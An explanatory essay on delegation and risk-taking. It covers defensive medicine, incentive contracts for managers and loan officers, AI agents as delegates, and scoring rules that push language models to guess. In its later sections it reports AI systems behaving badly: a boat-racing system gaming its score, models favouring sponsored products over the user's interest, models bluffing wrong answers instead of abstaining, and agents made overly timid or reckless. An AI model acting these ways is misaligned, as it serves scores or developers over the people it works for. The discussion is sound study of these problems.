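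Moghtaderi and colleagues also found a change in the order of tests, which helps explain these results. Before the caps, doctors had often looked for heart disease by catheterization, passing a thin tube into the heart. After the caps, they were more likely to begin with a stress test, which is less precise but much less invasive, and less likely to follow it with catheterization. The researchers think doctors became more willing to tolerate uncertainty. If so, the extra stress tests reflected less defensive medicine, and counting tests would be the wrong way to measure it.

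Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduced services other than childbirth and diagnostic testing, and that patients did not generally do worse. But they cite one study that found more deaths from medical or surgical complications after caps, and another that found more non-fatal safety incidents. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore prevent some carelessness and cause some waste. Many of these studies compare states that changed their laws in different years, which can distort the results, as it can in the research on takeover laws.

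### Why the surveys suggest more

The surveys measure how many doctors practice defensive medicine, while the experiments measure how much extra care results. Even if 93% of doctors sometimes order needless tests, those tests could account for a small share of spending. In the military study, removing the right to sue reduced inpatient care by only 5%.

Doctors also order most tests for several reasons. The doctor who earns $30 from the headache scan might honestly say that fear of a lawsuit was one of them. But the doctor would still order the scan if nobody could sue, so an experiment would find no effect.

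Doctors' fears may also have little to do with their actual legal risk. Schneider's *Defensive medicine tied to physician perceptions, not damage caps* reports on research by Emily Carrier and colleagues, who found that defensive practice was related to how much risk doctors thought they faced, not to whether their state capped damages. This makes sense because a cap does little to reduce the stress and lost time of a lawsuit.

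The experiments may understate the problem too. If less legal risk leads doctors to order fewer needless tests but also to accept difficult patients more often, total spending might hardly change even though both forms of defensive medicine have decreased. Military doctors may also have learned their habits from colleagues who worried about lawsuits. Removing liability for one group of patients might not change what doctors regard as normal care, even if removing it everywhere gradually could. So 5% is a reasonable estimate of immunity's effect on these inpatients' care, but not of all that fear of lawsuits has added to medicine.

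### Protection for doctors who follow guidelines

If doctors order needless tests because they are unsure what a court will accept, one remedy is to tell them in advance, for example by protecting any doctor who followed official guidelines. But a guideline on when to order a scan may be little help to a doctor who misread one or operated badly. Doctors can also use this defence only after a patient has sued, when they are already suffering the stress and lost time.

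Georgia, South Carolina and Texas adopted a broader protection, making malpractice harder to prove in emergency care. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite a 2014 study by Waxman and colleagues that found lower charges per emergency visit in Georgia, no clear change in charges in the other two states, and no effect on diagnostic testing. Emergency doctors may have doubted that the laws would protect them, or they may have had other reasons for ordering tests.

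### When doctors disagree with AI

AI systems now help doctors read scans and choose treatments, and the AI's advice can become evidence in a lawsuit. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed a bleed in a stroke patient's brain. When the description did not mention AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. That share was 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

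Telling participants how often the AI made mistakes helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, learning how often it wrongly cleared a scan reduced the share of participants siding with the patient from one half to one third.

How the radiologist used the AI mattered too. In a second experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had rejected a correct AI warning. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty if the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the warning. This fell to 53% if the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the warning. The extra reading could be useful, but a hospital might require it mainly because it looks better in court.

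Both experiments concerned radiologists who missed something. A radiologist who accepts a false warning makes the opposite mistake, and the patient may then undergo unnecessary tests. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that these incentives discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI and that patients suffer as a result. The same incentive leads doctors to order the headache scan, and an AI warning strengthens it by making an omission harder to defend.

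For treatment decisions, jurors may be less inclined to punish doctors who reject AI advice. Tacconelli and colleagues asked people to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm after receiving either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended one of the doses, and the doctor had either followed or rejected its advice. Participants rated how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average ratings from 1,202 American adults were:

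| | AI recommended this dose | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor gave the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Doctor gave the nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Participants rated the same dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. Following customary practice still helped the doctor, but less when the AI disagreed. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, participants rated following its advice and following custom as about equally reasonable.

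Physicians in a German sample of 248 also thought that rejecting standard advice was less reasonable than following it. Their views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts usually leave the decision to a jury. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. But the differences were less than one point on the scale, and participants did not discuss the case with other jurors or hear from opposing lawyers.

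*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that nobody has yet tested whether AI increases defensive testing, but it describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers did far worse when it was wrong. The suggestions were wrong much more often than those of real systems, and nobody faced a lawsuit. If radiologists already follow bad advice this readily, fear of having to defend a disagreement with an AI in court could make them even less likely to trust their own reading.

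Doctors may also become responsible for AI advice they never asked for. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that malpractice law may come to require doctors to ask whether patients have taken advice about medicines from a chatbot. In one case they mention, ChatGPT wrongly reported no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and verapamil, a heart drug. Asking about such advice could prevent serious harm, so this extra caution might be worthwhile even if fear of a lawsuit motivates it.

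## Contracts that bring a delegate's risk-taking back into line

An employer has more control over pay than over lawsuits or reputations, so economists have looked for contracts that lead a self-interested delegate to take the risks the principal would have chosen.

### When both parties rank every gamble alike

Suppose a delegate earns a tenth of the outcome, and both parties have the square-root utility used earlier. If the outcome is w, the delegate's utility is √(0.1w) and the principal's is √(0.9w), which is three times as much, so any choice that is best for the delegate is also best for the principal. For example, both prefer the sure 10 to an even chance of 0 or 24.

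Ross credits Robert Wilson with the general condition, known as similarity:

U(w − f) = aG(f) + b, where a is positive

In the example, a is 3 and b is 0. If the principal is risk-neutral instead, the principal wants the gamble but the delegate, paid the same commission, still refuses it. To change the delegate's choice, the fee has to curve upwards. With a = 9 and b = 0, it pays nothing for an outcome of 0, 1 for 10 and about 4.6 for 24, compared with 2.4 for 24 under the commission. The delegate now takes the gamble, but this contract puts extra risk on the only party who dislikes risk. The cheapest way to share the risk would be a fixed wage, but that would give the delegate no reason to prefer one choice to another.

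A contract can align choices and share risk efficiently only if the fee f is linear in w. Risk sharing is efficient when U′(w − f) = λG′(f) for some constant λ, which means neither party could gain by trading money in good outcomes for money in bad ones. Differentiating the similarity condition gives U′(w − f)(1 − f′) = aG′(f)f′. Together these equations imply (1 − f′)/f′ = a/λ, so the fee's slope, f′, is constant.

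Ross found that such a contract can exist only if the two parties' risk tolerance, −G′/G″ for the delegate and −U′/U″ for the principal, changes linearly with money and with the same slope. With square-root utility the slope is 2, so two people with that utility can use a straight commission. A principal whose risk tolerance is the same at every level of wealth has a slope of 0 and would not match a delegate with square-root utility.

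Few employers know their employees' utility functions, and a delegate's savings and career prospects also affect which risks look attractive. Most managers could not cover even a tenth of a large company's losses. Differing beliefs also complicate the theory. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrected Wilson's main result by showing that a group whose members disagree about the odds can sometimes share a joint payoff without a linear contract.

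The similarity condition also leaves out effort. Harris and Raviv (1979) pointed out that the two parties in Wilson's and Ross's work differ only in their attitudes to risk, whereas most delegates would also rather work less.

### Paying for effort without distorting choices

The tension between motivating delegates to work and sparing them risk matters especially when their work is to find out which risks are worth taking. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) also describes this tension.

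Suppose a manager can keep an existing business that is certain to earn 10, or replace it with a project that earns 20 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. By investigating, the manager can learn whether the project's chance of success is 90%, 60% or 30%, which are equally likely beforehand. A risk-neutral principal wants the project in the first two cases. The manager is paid 1 for keeping the existing business and nothing if the project fails. The manager's utility is the square root of this pay, minus 0.1 if the manager investigates.

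| Manager's pay for a success | Utility gained from the information | What the manager does | Firm's average earnings before pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | Keeps the existing business without investigating | 10 |
| 4 | 0.13 | Investigates, then chooses correctly | 13.3 |
| 9 | 0.03 | Starts the project without investigating | 12 |

A payment of 2, equal to a flat tenth of earnings, is too small to make the search worthwhile, so the manager chooses the safe option. With a payment of 9, even a 30% chance of success is almost worth taking, so the manager gains little from learning the odds and goes ahead without searching.

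The middle contract works, but it is expensive. The manager's pay averages 2.33, but the manager values it no more than a sure 1.78. The difference of 0.55 compensates the manager for risk that a risk-neutral principal could have borne at no cost. A principal who tries to save that money may get less effort or a more timid manager.

Lambert (1986), in *Executive Effort and Selection of Risky Projects*, studied executives who must gather information and act on it, and found that they invest too little in risky projects under some conditions and too much under others. The conflict is milder when choices matter much more than effort. Diamond showed in a simple model that the best pay schedule approaches a straight line as the cost of effort shrinks relative to the payoffs.

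The principal may also deliberately distort which projects are chosen. In the model in *Incentives, project choice, and dynamic multitasking* (Szydlowski, 2019), firms give up some valuable projects because motivating the manager would cost too much. After bad results, they may assign the manager a project that loses money, because punishing the manager with unpleasant work costs less than dismissal.

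### Why stock options can make a manager cautious

Stock options let a manager buy the company's shares at a fixed price. They are worth more when the share price could vary more widely, so they seem well suited to making a timid manager take more risk. *How Important Are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?* (Review of Finance) describes the argument that chief executives should be paid to take risks as well as to work, because they will otherwise take too few risks.

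But options have two opposing effects on a risk-averse manager. *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (Shue and Townsend, 2017) attributes this point to Ross (2004). Options' limited downside encourages risk-taking (the convexity effect), but they also make the manager's wealth more sensitive to the share price, which discourages it (the magnification effect).

Suppose a safe plan will bring the share price to 110, while a risky plan will bring it to 150 or 80 with equal probability. The risky plan gives a higher average price, 115. The manager has square-root utility and no other wealth.

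| Manager holds | Wealth under the safe plan | Wealth under the risky plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share | 110 | 150 or 80 | Risky plan |
| One option to buy at 60 | 50 | 90 or 20 | Safe plan |
| One option to buy at 100 | 10 | 50 or 0 | Risky plan |

The option to buy at 60 gives no protection here because the price never falls that low. A drop from 110 to 80 would cost a shareholder 27% of their wealth, but it would cost the holder of this option 60%. The option to buy at 100 does protect its holder, but perhaps too much, because that manager would also accept an even chance of 150 or 50, which is worth 10 less on average than the safe plan.

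Companies usually set the purchase price at the current share price. An option may therefore encourage risk when the company grants it and discourage risk after the shares have risen. Benischke, Martin and Glaser (2018), in *CEO equity risk bearing and strategic risk taking*, studied 158 chief executives and found that the tendency to become more cautious as option wealth grew was stronger in conscientious executives and weaker in extraverted ones.

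### What happened when option pay changed

Companies that want more risk may grant more options, so a correlation between options and risk-taking is weak evidence that options cause it. *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking* (Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu, 2012) instead uses a change in American accounting rules that took effect in December 2005. The new rules required companies to report the fair value of options as an expense, whereas previously they could grant options at the current share price without reporting any expense.

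Options' share of chief executives' pay then fell by about 17 percentage points. The companies facing the largest accounting charges cut options most, and the cuts were mostly unrelated to how much a company stood to gain from risk-taking. Hayes and colleagues found little evidence that companies became safer. They concluded that options had been popular more because of favourable accounting than because companies wanted bolder managers.

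Shue and Townsend object that many companies replaced the options with shares, which also affect a manager's attitude to risk. Some of those shares paid out only above a performance threshold and so worked much like options. The rule also changed for every company at once, which left no comparison group. A later study of the same change, *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, found that managers did take less risk where nothing else made up for the lost incentive. *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management* found that, after the change, oil and gas companies that had paid their chief executives in options hedged much more than those that had not.

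Shue and Townsend looked for increases in option grants whose timing had little to do with a company's plans. Many companies set grants for about two years at a time. Some fix the value of each year's grant, so the value tends to jump when a new cycle starts. Shue and Townsend predicted those jumps from the length of the previous cycle, because managers might have renegotiated the current one. Other companies fix the number of options. If the share price rises by 20%, a yearly grant worth $1 million becomes worth $1.2 million at a company that fixes the number, but stays at $1 million at one that fixes the value. Shue and Townsend compared the two kinds of company when share prices rose or fell across a whole industry.

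Both methods gave similar results. A 10% increase in newly granted options made the share price 2.8 to 4.2% more volatile. Risk did not rise significantly in years when a new cycle should have started but the grant did not grow, which suggests that the options themselves caused the increase in risk. The effect was three to five times larger where new options made up a large share of the executive's options, as one would expect if older options had started to make executives more cautious.

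This evidence is stronger than the evidence from the accounting change, and it suggests that the convexity effect usually dominates. But nearly half of the extra volatility came from borrowing, and the effect on investment was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A board that grants options to encourage bolder projects may instead end up with a company that has more debt, which gives its owners more reason to take risks with their lenders' money.

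### Loan officers under different pay schemes

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, could observe each decision and knew how it would turn out. They recruited 206 loan officers from Indian banks, typically with ten years' experience, and paid them to assess real small-business loan applications that a lender had already processed. Each session contained four applications for loans that borrowers had repaid on schedule, one for a loan that had gone bad and one that the lender had rejected.

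Under the basic scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a good loan, nothing for approving a bad one and 10 for declining. A risk-neutral officer would therefore approve any loan with more than a 50% chance of repayment. That is far too lenient for a bank. For example, a bank that earns 20 on a repaid loan of 100 and loses 90 on a default should require at least an 82% chance of repayment. Fining the officer 35 rupees for each default would raise the officer's threshold to that level.

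A second scheme penalised defaults and paid more for good loans. Officers studied the applications more carefully, and profit per approved loan rose by up to 3.5% of the median loan, or about $220, while lending fell only slightly. A third scheme paid for every approval, whether or not the loan was repaid, and reduced profit per loan by up to 5%, or about $320. Officers on this scheme still did not approve everything, perhaps because they cared about their reputations.

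Paying officers for approvals also affected how they described the risks. They gave each applicant a credit rating, which did not affect their pay and which they knew the staff would not review. Officers with strong incentives to approve still rated loans of the same quality as much as 0.3 standard deviations higher. A bank that relied on those ratings might underestimate the risk of its worst loans.

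### Deferred pay and clawback

Deferring a bonus gives losses time to appear before the delegate collects the money. Suppose a trader can make a bet each year that has a 90% chance of earning 1 and a 10% chance of losing 20. The bet loses 1.1 a year on average, but a trader who receives a tenth of any profit and bears no losses will still make it, because the trader expects to collect 0.45 over five years.

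If the firm holds back the bonuses for those five years and cancels them after any loss, the trader has a 59% chance of collecting 0.5, worth about 0.30 on average. The bet is less attractive but still worth making, because the trader can lose only the bonuses from the bet. If the trader also has 1 in deferred pay from earlier work, the 41% chance of forfeiting it costs 0.41 on average, which is more than the 0.30 from the bonuses, so the trader refuses the bet.

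The same rule can make the trader timid. A bet with an even chance of earning 8 or losing 2 is worth 3 to the firm on average. The trader would turn it down, because on average it would add 0.4 to the bonus but take 0.5 from the deferred pay. A large balance of deferred pay exposes a delegate to the firm's bad luck much as a large shareholding does.

Delaying pay also weakens incentives, because people value later money less. When Cole and colleagues paid loan officers three months late, measures of their effort fell by 5 to 14%, and the quality of their loans declined somewhat. The delay also weakened the harmful effect of paying for approvals. The experiment measured only the drawback of delay, because the researchers already knew which loans would fail. A real bank would learn more about its loans by waiting, and more than 90% of the defaults in this sample came within the first five months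 of the loan.

A clawback takes back money already paid to the delegate. Cole and colleagues imitated one by giving some loan officers 200 rupees that they could lose by approving a series of bad loans. These officers worked harder and lent more conservatively, but the effect on profit per loan was moderate. Clawback therefore reduces the recklessness that comes from limited liability, though it may also make delegates pass up some opportunities that would benefit the principal. Its effect is also limited by how much the employer can recover, and Szydlowski notes that clawback provisions are often narrow. Where pay cannot fall far enough, a firm may have to ration capital instead.

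### Judging the decision instead of the result

A principal can avoid punishing bad luck by judging whether a decision was sensible given what the delegate knew at the time. Shavell (1979), in *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship*, analysed how a delegate's fee should change when the principal has even imperfect information about what the delegate did, as well as about the outcome. With good enough information, the fee can depend less on luck. A football coach would have less to fear from a failed fourth-down attempt if his employer judged the decision by the odds at the time. Judging decisions this way can also reveal reckless choices that happened to turn out well.

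To detect timidity, the principal needs a record of the options the delegate turned down and the odds of each. The delegate often supplies that record and may distort it. In the model in *Risk, Return, and Moral Hazard* (Dye 1999), managers always understate what they expect their project to earn, and do so more when bonuses are a larger part of their pay. Loan officers who were paid for approvals instead overstated their loans' prospects. Delegates may also choose whatever is easiest to justify on paper. For example, courts judge doctors by their conduct in negligence cases, and some doctors respond by ordering tests that patients do not need.

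A principal can check forecasts against results over many decisions. If a loan officer gives each of 100 loans a 90% chance of repayment and only 75 borrowers repay, bad luck is an unlikely explanation unless something such as a recession hit them all at once. Scoring rules can tie the officer's pay to the accuracy of these probabilities. But an executive who makes one large acquisition every few years makes too few forecasts for this test, so the board must judge for itself whether the odds were reasonable.

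## Whether an AI agent is like a delegate with incentives

A contract changes what a delegate does by changing what the delegate earns. An AI agent earns nothing, but developers train AI systems by scoring their behaviour, and the scores may influence an agent in some of the ways that pay influences a person. Lessons from managers and doctors might therefore apply to AI agents, though this is not obvious.

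A user might ask an AI agent to book a flight home that lands before a daughter's recital, and to move a dentist's appointment if the two clash. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (2026), use this example to show how much such a system decides on its own. It could buy a cheap flight with a tight connection or an expensive direct one. The user is the principal and the AI agent is the delegate, but the developer, not the user, chose how the agent weighs a missed recital against a higher fare. Several companies may have shared in that choice, with one training the model, another running it and a third building the product around it. The agent's choices also affect third parties, such as the dentist.

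A human delegate usually makes the choices and collects the pay. Here the AI agent makes the choices, while the developer receives the revenue and the complaints. The argument that AI agents will inherit distorted risk attitudes therefore needs three premises:

- Training scores act on a model as pay acts on a person.
- Those scores, and the caution settings that govern how readily a system refuses, hedges, asks or stops, follow the developer's gains and losses more than the user's.
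- The user has an attitude to risk from which the AI agent's choices can depart.

### Training scores and pay

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, each result gets a score called the reward, and an algorithm makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), argues that the model usually isn't trying to get reward, though people often describe it that way. Someone who enjoys a pizza becomes more likely to repeat the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby", and few of those thoughts were about pleasure. Likewise, a robot that scores points for binning rubbish should develop habits concerning rubbish, and need not come to value the points. Training does select high-scoring models, but this doesn't show that they value the score, since evolution selected for leaving descendants and people mostly care about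 other things.

Turner limits the essay to methods that adjust a model's behaviour directly, without planning from a model of the world. A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that the claim fails even for these methods because of meta-learning, in which training produces a model that itself learns from feedback. That inner learning might pursue reward.

For risk attitudes, it may not matter who is right. Take the low bonus target from the first section, and give a model 1 point if the outcome reaches 10 and none otherwise. It can choose a sure 10 or an even chance of 24 or nothing. Let p be the probability that it picks the gamble, written as 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a number that training adjusts. A simple training method adds this amount to θ at each step:

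p(1 − p) × (average score of the gamble − average score of the sure 10)

The average scores are 0.5 and 1, so θ falls. If p starts at 50%, it drops to 47% after one step and to about 5% after 50. To a risk-neutral user, the model is now timid, although nothing in the calculation represents a wish for points. The method favours a higher average score regardless of the spread, so any induced risk attitude comes from nonlinear scoring, as it does for a risk-neutral delegate.

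The argument therefore needs only the shaping, but shaping tells us less about how a model will behave than a real desire for points would. When the sure payment fell to 9 in the first section, the delegate with this bonus switched to the gamble. A trained model might not, because the rules "take the certain option" and "take the option most likely to reach 10" earned the same scores in training. Turner gives the example of a goal that is always the only red object in view, so rewarding a model for reaching the goal also rewards it equally for reaching red objects. Scores are a reasonable guide to how a model will lean in situations like those in training, and a worse guide elsewhere. Language models also start with habits from human text, and even after training on scores they can depart from the choice a rational agent would make.

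### Whose gains and losses shape the settings

A developer's interests can favor an AI agent that is too timid or one that is too reckless. Suppose rebooking a trip has a 90% chance of gaining the user 100 and a 10% chance of costing them 200, for an average gain of 70. The developer earns 1 from a success but loses 20 in complaints after a failure, for an average loss of 1.1, so it prefers the agent to refuse. Now suppose filling in a form gains the user 4 if it goes well but has a 10% chance of an error that costs them 50, for an average loss of 1.4. If users rarely trace such errors to the agent, the developer earns 1 each time and prefers the agent to go ahead.

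*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), an OpenAI-funded report for the research group Rethink Priorities, describes a real case of the second kind. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system, and the replacement delayed hard braking by a second, partly to avoid false alarms. Federal investigators thought the disabled system would probably have prevented the crash. But they named the test driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and prosecutors charged only her.

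In *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), 35 IBM developers of AI agent products each ranked five risks relevant to their own product and explained the order. Fourteen considered whether a risk would make the agent work badly, 13 whether it would deter users, and 12 how badly the product might fail after release. Eleven mentioned the consequences of breaking regulations, and nine mentioned clients' concerns or business priorities. They paid less attention to wider harms, such as lost jobs. One developer had put off addressing the risk of exploiting users' trust until much later in development.

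Developers and users share many interests, since poor work hurts both. The developer of an agent that handled credit card queries put accuracy first partly because mistakes could cost users heavily. Their interests diverge when users cannot see a harm or when someone else suffers it.

The interviews also show pressure toward both caution and risk. Developers often reduced risk by making their agents do less. Fifteen limited the agent's ability to adapt, for example with predetermined actions, and seven required people to approve or revise what it did. One had turned an adaptable agent into a fixed workflow. But 22 said safeguards raised engineering costs, 12 said safeguards could hurt performance, and nine said they postponed safeguards because of time pressure.

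This evidence moderately supports the premise. Lee and colleagues studied only one company, and their counts show how many people raised a consideration, not how much it influenced a decision. They studied how developers controlled products built on AI models, not how anyone chose the scores for training those models. They also did not ask users whether they would have preferred a bolder agent, so some of the restrictions may have suited users.

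There is more direct evidence that AI systems can put a company's interests ahead of the user's. Cheong and colleagues cite a study by Wu and others in which most of the 23 language models tested recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Finding out whether such interests also distort how much risk AI systems take would require a separate test.

### Which attitude to risk the user is owed

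Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine two people, Nate and Kate, who both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a dull one. Each has a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant and is certain to get one at the dull restaurant. Nate tries for the fashionable restaurant, while Kate books the dull one. They differ in how much risk they will accept, so an AI assistant could not choose for them based on their tastes and the odds alone.

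The developer often has to pick an attitude to risk for people it knows little about. In *Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak proposes that in such cases you should assume "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason", unless you know the person's attitude is different, in which case you should follow theirs. Suppose an acquaintance has a painful shoulder, equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat will greatly help a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice will do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks you should choose ice, even if you would choose heat for yourself, because you cannot subject someone to a risk you are not sure they would take.

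"Within reason" matters a great deal, because Buchak thinks someone who never drives for fear of an accident is being unreasonable. According to Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Buchak puts the limit close to caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half. In Buchak's theory, a gamble with two outcomes is worth

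worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral person has r(p) = p. At Buchak's rough limit, r(0.5) is 1/6. If the amounts are already in units of utility, the even chance of 24 or nothing is worth 12 to the risk-neutral person and only 4 to the most cautious reasonable one. An AI agent that followed the rule for an unknown user would refuse this gamble in favour of a sure 5. It would give up a sure 10 only if the prize were more than 60.

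On this view, an AI agent that looks timid is often showing proper respect for a stranger. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that missed gains are losses too. If a financial planner is more cautious than the client, the client is less likely to lose savings but also less likely to earn a high return, and can fairly complain about the missed return. They argue that treating the loss of existing wealth as far worse than the loss of future income already assumes a strong aversion to risk, which is what the rule was supposed to justify. In the example, a risk-neutral user whose AI agent takes the sure 5 gives up 7 on average. The user may never learn of the riskier option, so the developer may never hear a complaint.

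The objection is a good reason to take the drawbacks of maximum caution into account, but it does not make risk neutrality the right default. Clatterbuck and colleagues themselves report that most people are somewhat risk-averse in most situations. Buchak rejects the natural compromise of giving the AI agent a typical user's attitude to risk, because knowing that most people would take a risk does not justify imposing it on someone who might be in a sizable minority that would refuse.

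Developers can avoid some of this by asking users about their attitudes to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest offering a choice of travel assistants, from very cautious to risk-neutral, and publishing how many flights each assistant's users missed. They warn against inferring people's attitudes from choices between imaginary lotteries, which give inconsistent results. They consider people's general descriptions of their own attitudes more reliable.

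When the developer knows nothing about the user, the third premise holds only for choices outside the reasonable range. An AI agent that took a sure 3 over the even gamble would be too cautious even by Buchak's standard, and one that chose the gamble over a sure 13 would be too bold for anyone who is not risk-seeking. Between 4 and 12, reasonable people disagree, so refusing the gamble is not by itself evidence of a distortion.

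### One setting for many users

A developer's choice of setting applies to many people at once, so the developer may judge a gamble differently from a single user. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), Thoma asks whether an artificial agent should act for its individual user or for people who control many such agents, such as designers and regulators. An individual may reasonably be risk-averse, but Thoma argues that someone who considers all the choices together should want each one to be risk-neutral, because that almost certainly gives a better total.

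Suppose 1,000 users each face the choice between a sure 10 and the even gamble, with independent outcomes. If they all gamble, they will get about 12,000 in total, and the chance that they get less than the certain 10,000 is below one in a million. But about half of them will get nothing, and unlike a diversified shareholder, they have no share in the other users' winnings. A developer that judged the setting by its average result could therefore be reckless towards many of its users.

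Buchak's rule has a problem here too. Suppose all 1,000 users have the most cautious reasonable attitude. Each values the gamble at 4 and wants the sure 10. But if the developer applies the same cautious weighting to the total, the rule strongly favors the gambles, because their total is almost certain to be close to 12,000. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel similarly objects that Buchak's use of the rule to decide how a society should share benefits can lead to choices that go against everyone's rational preferences. Mogensen argues that respecting people's attitudes requires working out how good the gamble is for each person before combining the results. For a developer, that means asking what each user would accept.

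The aggregate view is more persuasive when one user faces many similar choices, as a company does when ten of its managers each propose a risky project. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that many people would refuse a single bet with an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing $750, but would accept 100 such bets. An AI agent that makes hundreds of small decisions for one person should therefore usually take more risk in each than that person would take in a single decision.

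### What an AI agent lacks

An AI agent has no savings tied up in one company and no career to protect, so it lacks the reasons for caution that undiversified managers and young fund managers have. Cheong and colleagues write that liability cannot deter something with no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. Legal penalties can affect an agent's behaviour only through the people who build and use it. Its developer does have a reputation to lose, and one copy's public mistake may damage trust in every copy.

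This removes some of the problems with human contracts. A firm has to compensate a risk-averse manager for bearing risk, but a developer can put a heavy penalty in the training scores without paying anyone. Training scores also don't need a floor, and can fall to −1,000 as easily as to −1. If the scoring flattens out for bad results and so encourages gambling, the developer can change it.

A developer can also give a model the same choice, with known odds, thousands of times and retrain it if the answers are too timid or too reckless. A board can rarely do this with a chief executive. But the developer has to want to correct the model, and its own incentives may have caused the distortion. Until the developer acts, every copy of the model has the same fault. A timid model can therefore turn down projects for all its users at once, whereas if one timid manager turns down a project, managers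 at other companies may still accept similar ones.

Human delegates have interests of their own, whereas a designer sets an AI's goal. This may be the largest difference between them, but it does not rule out conflict. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that designers can almost never write down everything they want, just as people cannot write a complete contract. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Similarly, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, it circled the targets that earned points without finishing the race. When the score diverges from what the human wants, the human and the AI are in effect pursuing different goals, so the economics of conflicting interests is relevant.

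Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also point out that human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms, and they want researchers to build AI that can fill gaps in the same way. Risk is easy to leave out. For example, a score that counts completed bookings doesn't specify how much of the user's money to risk on a tight connection. A human assistant would have some idea of how much risk is normal, but a model trained on that score might learn to ignore that norm.

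Most economic models of delegation assume that the principal knows every action open to the delegate, and very few consider a principal who is less capable than the delegate. They cannot show how likely an AI agent is to find a harmful action that nobody foresaw, because they assume there are none. Their results also depend heavily on the details of the task. They are more useful when the user or developer knows the options and can estimate the odds, as with the choice between two flights.

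## Training rewards for answering, guessing and abstaining

A model that receives a factual question can give an answer, which may be wrong, or abstain by saying that it does not know. This is one of the simplest risky choices an AI system makes, and developers can measure how often its answers are right. It is therefore a good place to check whether training scores can make a model timid or reckless. (Abstaining here means admitting ignorance, not refusing a request as dangerous.)

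### Why a guess always pays

Developers commonly give a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday and picks a date at random, it scores 1/365 on average, while abstaining scores 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer. They compare models to students who bluff in exams. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

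This scoring gives zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The high-target bonus in the first section was also flat at the bottom, which made a long shot with a 30% chance of success pay better than a sure 10.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of AI models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but perhaps less than it would give a fair answer containing false claims. A model that admits uncertainty will therefore usually rank below an otherwise identical model that guesses.

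Models already make errors when they have only learned to imitate text, so scoring does not explain every wrong answer. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear just once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Scoring helps explain why, after later training, models still give wrong answers instead of abstaining.

### The error penalty

A developer can discourage guessing by taking away λ points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability q of being right, its average score from answering is

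q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

Abstaining scores 0, so the model should answer only if q is greater than λ/(1 + λ).

| Error penalty (λ) | Answer only if q is above | Average score if q = 20% | Average score if q = 70% | Average score if q = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 90% | −7 | −2 | 0.5 |

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the user. If a user loses nine times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, λ is 9, and a model that answers with a 70% chance of being right is reckless. With the same 70% chance, abstaining would be timid for a user whose λ is 1, who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one.

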